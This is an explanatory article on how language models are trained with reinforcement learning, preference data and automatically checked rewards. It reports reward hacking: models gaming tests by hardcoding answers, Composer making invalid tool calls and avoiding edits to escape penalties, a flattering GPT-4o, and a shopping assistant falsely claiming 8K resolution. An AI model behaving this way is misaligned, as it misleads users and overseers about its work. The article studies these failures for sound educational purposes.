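# How AI systems learn from feedback on their actions, and how reward design fails

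## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from the consequences of its actions?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, something assigns a number to the result, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. Developers have long used it for board games and robots, and now use it for the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

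Much other training, called supervised learning, works by copying. Each training example pairs a situation with the correct response, and training moves the system's output towards that response. In reinforcement learning, the system isn't shown a correct response. It produces its own and receives only a score. A lost game of chess, for example, gets the same score whichever of the forty moves lost it. Nobody needs to be able to do the task well, as long as some person or program can recognise a good result, so the system can end up better than any example its developers could have shown it. However, what it learns depends heavily on the score.

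The idea is older than computers. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote that animals tend to repeat responses that bring satisfaction and to drop those that bring discomfort. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box represented one position in the game and held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random, then after the game added beads to the boxes used or removed some, depending on the result. Most researchers then turned to other kinds of learning, until Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto took the subject up again at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in late 1979. Much of the field's theory and vocabulary comes from their work.

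### The policy and how training changes it

MENACE has nearly all the parts of a modern system. Its boxes of beads are a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An action is anything the system can choose, such as a move in a game, a voltage for a robot's motor, or a word. One game is an episode, meaning one attempt at a task from its start until it is scored. The reward is the number assigned to an action or an episode in training, which changes the policy to increase that number. Today a neural network usually replaces the matchboxes, and the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, replace the beads.

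An action may pay off only much later, so training looks beyond the next reward to the return, which is the sum of all the rewards that follow the action, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward immediately after the action, R₂ is the next reward, and so on. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. If the only reward is R₃ = 1 and γ is 0.9, the return is 0.81. If γ is 1, rewards are not discounted, so when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, every action in the episode, including any mistake, has the same return.

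The policy-gradient update is the standard way of turning returns into changes in a neural network. For each action that the policy took, the training program works out which small change to the weights would make that action more probable in that situation. It then compares the return with a reference value, the baseline. If the return was higher than the baseline, the program makes the change; if lower, it makes the opposite change. The size of the step depends on the size of the difference. As a formula:

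θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here, θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. The gradient ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest. The step size α sets how far each update goes. The baseline b is often the average of recent rewards or an estimate of the usual reward in that situation.

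Suppose a policy has two actions, A and B, each with a weight of zero. The policy turns weights into probabilities by raising e to the power of each weight and dividing by the total, so each action starts at 0.5. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0; the baseline is 0.5 and the step size is 1. If the policy picks A, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A's weight and −0.5 for B's. The reward exceeds the baseline by 0.5, so A's weight goes up by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B's goes down by the same amount. The probability of A is now e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25), or about 0.62. If the policy picks A again, a second update raises that probability to about 0.71.

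Had the policy picked B, the reward would have fallen 0.5 short of the baseline, and the update would have made B less likely, again leaving A at 0.62. Without the baseline, picking A would raise its probability to 0.73, while picking B would change nothing, because the update is multiplied by the reward, which is zero. The baseline doesn't change the average update to the weights, but it makes individual updates steadier, which matters a good deal when rewards are noisy and attempts are expensive.

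G is the only quantity in the formula that depends on what the action brought about. If a faulty scoring program had given the 1 to B, the same arithmetic would have raised B to 0.62.

### A language model as a policy

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this already makes the model a policy. The situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The model needs no second network to choose actions. Training adjusts the weights so that sequences of tokens that earn more reward become more probable.

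Many current models also work as agents, which means they can call tools to search the web, read a file or run a command. For this kind of work, *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a whole tool call as one action. This is consistent with treating each token as an action, because the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows. For example, a command of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

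When a model only writes text, its next situation is certain to be the old text plus one token. When it calls a tool, the result comes from outside the model and joins the text it reads on its next turn. Developers call everything outside the model (the task, the tools and whatever produces the score) the environment. In *SAPO* (2026), a method for training agents over many turns, each response contains reasoning and then a command. Only the command goes to the environment, so the reasoning can affect the score only through the commands that come after it.

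Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has already learned a lot by copying text. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge but little habit of answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning then shows it prompts with good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, treats supervised fine-tuning as the first stage of post-training, followed by preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference tuning uses comparisons between responses, often through a reward model (a network that predicts people's judgements). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores responses with an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer.

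Not every model goes through all of these kinds of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the last kind, says that developers who work on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning and go straight from an instruction-following model to reinforcement learning. The guide also calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". The worked example above gives this some support, because an action that the policy never tries earns no score, so no update can reward it directly. Which actions a model is likely to try depends on what it has already learned from text.

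A model's weights normally don't change after release. If it deletes the wrong file for one user, it is no less likely to do the same to another user later. It can adapt within a conversation, because an error message becomes part of the text it reads next, and some products save notes from one conversation for use in another, but neither changes the weights. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that language models typically carry little or no information from one episode to the next. Events after release can change the policy only if the developer records them, turns them into rewards and trains the model again.

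Some developers do this quickly. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on what customers do with the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post that the teaching site Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens of real use, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it, all in about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Even with such a short cycle, the version a customer is using learns nothing from that customer, though the next version might.

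### From action to update, and where the chain breaks

Suppose an online shop's program refunds the wrong amount whenever a customer has used a discount code, and a model in training has to fix it. The model edits a file, which is the action. The consequence is that the shop's software behaves differently, in ways that may take months to show. The observation is the part of this that is recorded, here the output of twenty automatic tests. A grader turns the observation into a score, say 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. The policy-gradient update then makes every step of a successful attempt more likely.

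A grader is whatever produces the score. It can be a person, a test program, a reward model or another AI model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of agents, includes set-ups where language models supply both the environment and the reward. The twenty tests are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended objective, which is that customers get the right refund. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), developers rely on proxies because what people want from a model is expensive to measure, noisy and hard to observe.

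The score can be wrong. For example, one of the twenty tests may have expected the wrong refund for years, so that a correct repair scores 0 and a repair that preserves the mistake scores 1. The model might also write code that recognises the twenty test inputs and returns the expected answers, while real customers still get the wrong amount. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend (a later section gives the formal definition). Jackson and colleagues mention a simple case, in which models split code into artificially small functions because the reward included a measure of complexity.

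The score can also come too rarely. Say the repair takes sixty tool calls and the only reward comes after the last one, an arrangement *SAPO* calls common in multi-turn work. If every attempt fails, every return G and the average b are 0, so G − b is 0 and the update does nothing, no matter how close some attempts came. If an attempt succeeds, the call that found the bug gets the same credit as one that needlessly reinstalled a library.

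The score can also leave something out. The repaired program refunds the right amount and passes all twenty tests, but it also writes customers' card numbers to a log file that no test checks. It scores 1, the same as a clean repair, and training reinforces both. Adding more criteria to the reward helps only with what those criteria cover. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* defines the reward as a weighted sum of criteria chosen beforehand, so anything left out effectively has a weight of zero.

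Cursor ran into the last problem twice. At first the company discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. A failed attempt lowers the probability of what the model did, but a discarded attempt has no effect, so training discouraged ordinary failures but not invalid calls. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and asking a clarifying question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code. Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits, and would have edited less and less if Cursor had not changed the reward.

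Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder when real users supply the feedback, because people trying to get work done will object to it. That seems right for faults that users notice and that the reward counts. User feedback would not have helped with the broken tool calls, since any objections were discarded with the examples. Cursor caught the drop in editing through its monitoring, and the reward gave no sign of the problem.

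### Why consequences matter more now

Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton think that learning from consequences will soon overshadow learning from human text. They say that the human data that can still improve a strong model is running out, and that imitation cannot produce a theorem that nobody has yet proved. A system that acts and observes the results generates its own data, which improves as the system does. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

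This is a little hard to reconcile with the sculptor and the source, but the two views may differ mostly in scale. AlphaProof did start from human material, but it also had a very large number of attempts and a grader that is almost never wrong about a proof. Few other tasks allow both.

Silver and Sutton also object to the feedback that language models have mostly had, in which an expert rates a model's advice before anyone has followed it. They call this human prejudgement, and they think it limits performance because a model cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They want grounded rewards, which measure the results of the model's actions. An expert's rating of a cake recipe, for example, is grounded only if the expert has eaten the cake. They suggest rewards based on heart rate, sleep and activity for a health assistant, and on exam results for a language tutor.

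Such measurements come from the world, which removes one source of error, but they are still proxies. A student can raise her exam marks by practising on old papers without improving her spoken Spanish, and training a tutor on marks would not teach it to favour conversation. Silver and Sutton recognise this problem and outline a reward that a neural network computes from many signals, with corrections over time based on the user's satisfaction. This would catch many errors, but it reintroduces human judgement after the system has acted, and users can only correct for the consequences they notice.

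## How are people's preferences turned into a reward?

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to write tactful letters of complaint. No program can check whether a letter is tactful, and people struggle to say whether one deserves a 6 or a 7 out of 10. But most people can read two letters and pick the better one. Preference learning turns these choices into a reward. In its standard form, developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, then train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

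Reinforcement learning may need scores for thousands of hours of behaviour, so the reward model saves people a great deal of work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of what the policies did, and a reward model scored the rest. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing two attempts than when giving scores.

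### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a score, r, and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A leads by 1, it is expected to be preferred 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Chess ratings predict the results of games in much the same way.

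The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It reads a prompt and a response and produces a score. For each comparison in the data, the training program calculates a loss, which is a measure of how badly the scores predicted the person's choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(W) − r(L))

Here W is the response that the person preferred and L is the other one. If W's score is 1 higher than L's, the loss is 0.31; if it is 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the average loss by pushing W's score up and L's score down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the reward model gave to the person preferring L, which is 0.27 when W is ahead by 1 and 0.73 when it is behind by 1. If 73 out of 100 judges prefer A to B, the pushes in the two directions balance when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

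### Training the policy against the scores

The policy then trains by policy-gradient updates as before, with the reward model as its grader. The reward model is only reliable on responses fairly similar to the ones people compared, however, so developers subtract a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.) For a prompt x, training tries to maximise

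J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is taken over the responses y that the policy π generates. The starting policy π₀ is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the same responses, and is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the exact solution to this problem. The best policy, written here as π′, is

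π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, take the starting probability of each response, multiply it by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and divide by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [π′(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Putting this expression into J makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

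J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π′)

The policy does not affect the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π equals π′.

For example, suppose the starting model writes a curt letter with probability 0.8 and a tactful one with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. With β at 1, the tactful letter's weight becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 while the curt letter's stays at 0.8, so the best policy is tactful 40% of the time. With β at 0.5 it is tactful 65% of the time, and with β at 0.1, more than 99.9%. A small β therefore makes the policy depend heavily on the reward model, and a later section describes what happens when the reward model is wrong. If the starting model would never write a certain response, the formula leaves that response's probability at zero, whatever its reward.

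Training only approximates this solution, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

### Doing without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the reward could be put to another use. It expresses a response's reward through the policy's own probabilities, apart from the term β ln Z(x). That term is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it drops out. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with the loss

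loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(W | x) / π₀(W | x)] − β ln [π(L | x) / π₀(L | x)])

A response's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability when training began. Before the first update, both scores are zero, so the predicted chance of either choice is 50%. For the predicted chance of choosing W to reach 73% with β at 0.1, W has to become about 22,000 times likelier relative to L. If each response is 100 tokens long, this takes a rise of about 5% in the probability of each token in W and a similar fall for each token in L.

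DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Human judges comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about people, so errors in those assumptions distort the policy directly rather than through a reward model.

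### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues first tried preference learning on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips, lasting one to two seconds each, and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Each choice took three to five seconds. The reward model learned from these choices while the policy was still training, so people kept seeing the policy's latest behaviour.

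With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks, even though they were trained without the tasks' real rewards. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better as a reward than the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, but the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

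The method did much worse when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered, and nobody was comparing the new behaviour this produced.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine responses, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the pairs, and PPO with a KL penalty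 then trained the policy on 31,000 further prompts.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on preferences made the model worse at some standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on ordinary text.

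Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor did, with 72% accuracy for contractors whose data it had learned from and 70% for others. But the contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI's researchers had written their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to a particular group's preferences. They suspect that the instruction to reward humility about what one knows taught the model to hedge. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

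### What laboratories add to human comparisons

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things the company considers when choosing reward signals, such as whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The weights on these signals affect how the model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, and the model became flattering (discussed in a later section).

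Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it works with data platforms whose workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. So even a company with very capable models of its own still uses paid workers to choose between responses.

A language model can also make the comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The model reads two responses, usually along with written criteria, and picks one. Its choices then train a reward model just as a person's would. This is much cheaper and faster than hiring people, but as Wang and colleagues point out, the policy then learns another model's approximation of human values, including its omissions.

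A judge can also score a single response against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for the task. For a question about a painkiller, the rubric might give two points for stating the maximum dose correctly and one for a warning about alcohol, and the total would be the reward. A rubric is easier to inspect than a preference someone formed in a few seconds, and its wording directly affects the reward.

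The wording of an AI judge's instructions can have a large effect on its verdicts. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge to test their models, and found that it rated longer and more repetitive summaries higher than people did. When they told it to consider conciseness as well, DPO's win rate over PPO rose from 47% to 54%, closer to the 58% that human judges gave. The researchers had human verdicts to compare with, but a developer who relies on an AI judge because human verdicts are too expensive may not notice the difference.

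### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about people

The Bradley-Terry model scores every response to a prompt on one scale shared by all judges. If 60% of judges prefer response A to response B, A scores 0.41 higher than B, whether everyone is nearly indifferent or a large minority strongly objects to A. Judges may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive.

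They go further and argue that some answers express no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and give a different answer months later. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of human ratings, which reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, since a person can be consistently mistaken, but the reward clearly depends a good deal on whose ratings a developer keeps. The researchers accept that the model works reasonably well when one response is plainly better than the other.

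Judges also have to be able to see what matters. The original rewards for the simulated robots included a penalty for using too much force in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed it because a person watching a video can't see how hard a motor is working. More comparisons would not have taught the reward model about that force. Comparisons also can't teach a reward model about a hidden bug in a program or a false claim that the judge has no time to check.

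The last assumption is that judges' mistakes are unrelated to what they are judging. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person would answer at random. Such random mistakes make the scores less precise, and more data can compensate for them. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, lists common errors that favour particular kinds of response, such as longer ones or fluent but wrong ones. More data strengthens the reward model's bias towards those responses.

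Optimisation then magnifies the judges' biases. Suppose that judges choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which gives the longer answer a reward 0.41 higher. If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^4.055, or about 58. It then writes long answers 98% of the time, up from 50%.

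### A judgement made before the consequences

Even a careful and knowledgeable judge normally rates responses before anyone has acted on them, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended once the reward model had scored the response. Contractors didn't know where a response would appear or what a customer would do with it. For a while, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to mark whether responses were "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about later use. The researchers instead asked about things visible in the text, such as violent content.

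When people compare unfinished pieces of work, they favour the one they expect to turn out well, according to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). A reward model that treats their choice as a judgment of the work so far therefore credits that work for results that may never arrive. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that comparisons of finished responses can also mislead if they are made immediately and the consequences are delayed. For example, someone may prefer a plan for learning Spanish on Monday and find it impossible to keep up by Friday, but the recorded comparison will still favour that plan.

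This matters more when a response can influence the prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant, using DPO to train two versions of a small language model, with a larger model in place of human judges. For one version, the judge compared conversations as soon as the customer had decided what to buy. For the other, the judge first saw some information about how the decision had turned out, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

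The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products. Right after deciding, people rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate judgements and 3.69 for the other. After buyers found out whether the product met their requirement, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

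In a related training run, a model trained on immediate judgements told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. False claims looked the same as true ones when the judge rated them. Showing a judge the outcome is easy in the shop, because each purchase had a stated requirement and it was clear within minutes whether the product met it. It is much harder with advice about a career or an illness, where the outcome may take years and depend on many other things.

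## How do automatically checked results train a model?

When a maths problem has a known answer, a program can grade a model's attempt by comparing its final answer with the recorded one and returning 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. A program can also grade code by running a set of tests. Rewards computed this way are called verifiable rewards. They cost very little, so developers can score millions of attempts without hiring anyone, and fluent writing doesn't raise the score.

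In each round of training, the model attempts the same problem several times. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. A program checks every attempt, and an update to the model then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.

### Scoring attempts against each other

The policy-gradient update compares each return with a baseline. In PPO, a second network, usually about as large as the policy, provides this baseline by predicting the reward from each point in the response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less compute because it drops the second network and uses the average reward of several attempts at the same question as the baseline. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls GRPO the dominant algorithm for verifiable rewards and describes DAPO and GSPO as more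 efficient and stable successors.

GRPO gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group. The advantage replaces G − b in the earlier formula.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure. The average over all eight attempts is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

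Dividing by the standard deviation gives unusual results more weight. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. If seven pass, each gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward (a later section covers groups where every attempt fails).

When the reward depends only on the final result, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including any wrong turns.

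### DeepSeek-R1

The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed publicly how much a model could learn from automatic checks. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only by predicting text. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

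DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained this way, had two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether a maths answer was right or whether a program passed a set of test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the required tags. The content of the reasoning did not directly affect either reward.

At each training step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. Responses also grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The reward did not directly favour any of these changes, so presumably the longer attempts passed more often.

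Guo and colleagues avoided reward models in reasoning training because they had found that policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. They also wanted to avoid retraining the reward model, which takes a lot of computing and complicates the whole process.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added supervised fine-tuning on readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks. For general questions, which could not be checked automatically, they also used reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

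### Building an environment for an agent

Training a model on maths problems requires only questions and answers, but training an agent also requires an environment in which it can act. To turn the refund bug from the first section into an environment, a developer could start with a copy of the shop's code from just before a programmer fixed the bug. The developer puts the copy in a container, an isolated workspace that the training program can reset after every attempt. The model gets a description of the fault, tools for editing files and running commands, and a limit on the number of turns. It can't access the tests that check its fix until it has finished. Before training starts, the developer checks that some tests fail on the old code and that all the tests pass on the programmer's repaired version.

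A short program then turns the test results into a reward, such as the all-or-nothing score in the first section. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give credit for partial progress, but the old code may already pass 15 of the 20 tests. An attempt that left the code unchanged would then score 0.75, and GRPO would give it a positive advantage if most other attempts broke something.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, built a simpler environment where an agent answers questions using a search tool. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. Some questions need two searches in order. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who directed it. The agent has up to five rounds, and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the recorded one. The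 comparison ignores capital letters, articles and final punctuation.

The researchers built this environment themselves but took its 200 training questions from HotPotQA, a public dataset. Academic teams often reuse existing material. AI companies also write their own environments and buy others from specialist firms, while Cursor trains on its customers' real work.

Running the tests for a large software project can take far longer than comparing two numbers, so Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chatbot model from the same company.

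### New abilities or more reliable ones?

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may have become reliable at problems it used to solve occasionally. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining text already contained many examples of worked reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from accuracy on one attempt, so they use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

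Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with trained versions in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. One experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 maths problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

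| Training steps | Trained problems, 1 attempt | Trained problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce the correct solutions, and that training made it more likely to produce them, though it lost some of the rarer ones. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Distillation, in which a model learns by copying a stronger model's reasoning, did increase the range of problems solved.

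Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a base model often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that hundreds of attempts give it many chances to do so. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts, but had little or no advantage on three other sets of problems.

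The objection is reasonable for competition maths, where every answer is a whole number. It doesn't explain the coding results, because a faulty program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues had also read a base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school maths problems it solved, and for 24 of them found at least one answer reached by sound reasoning.

The difficulty of the training problems may explain much of the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) pre-trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which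 the models could solve only sometimes, pass@128 rose both on those and on problems with 15 to 20. An attempt counted only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a similar view as the current consensus: training may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the base model can do, and elsewhere mostly makes the model more reliable.

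Models do less well on problems that need an idea they lack. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved the maths skills it trained, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then tried three rounds of training, each starting with a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems the model rarely or never solved. Afterwards, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. The new ideas probably came from the teacher, which would fit what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

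Longer training has given mixed results. In the table above, pass@256 falls as training continues. Wen and colleagues cite a prolonged run called ProRL, in which researchers detected new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. They also cite another model, AceReason-Nemotron, which improved at up to 1,024 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mostly improved formatting, while sustained training added a modest gain in reasoning. In the same study, a small model got 29 problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

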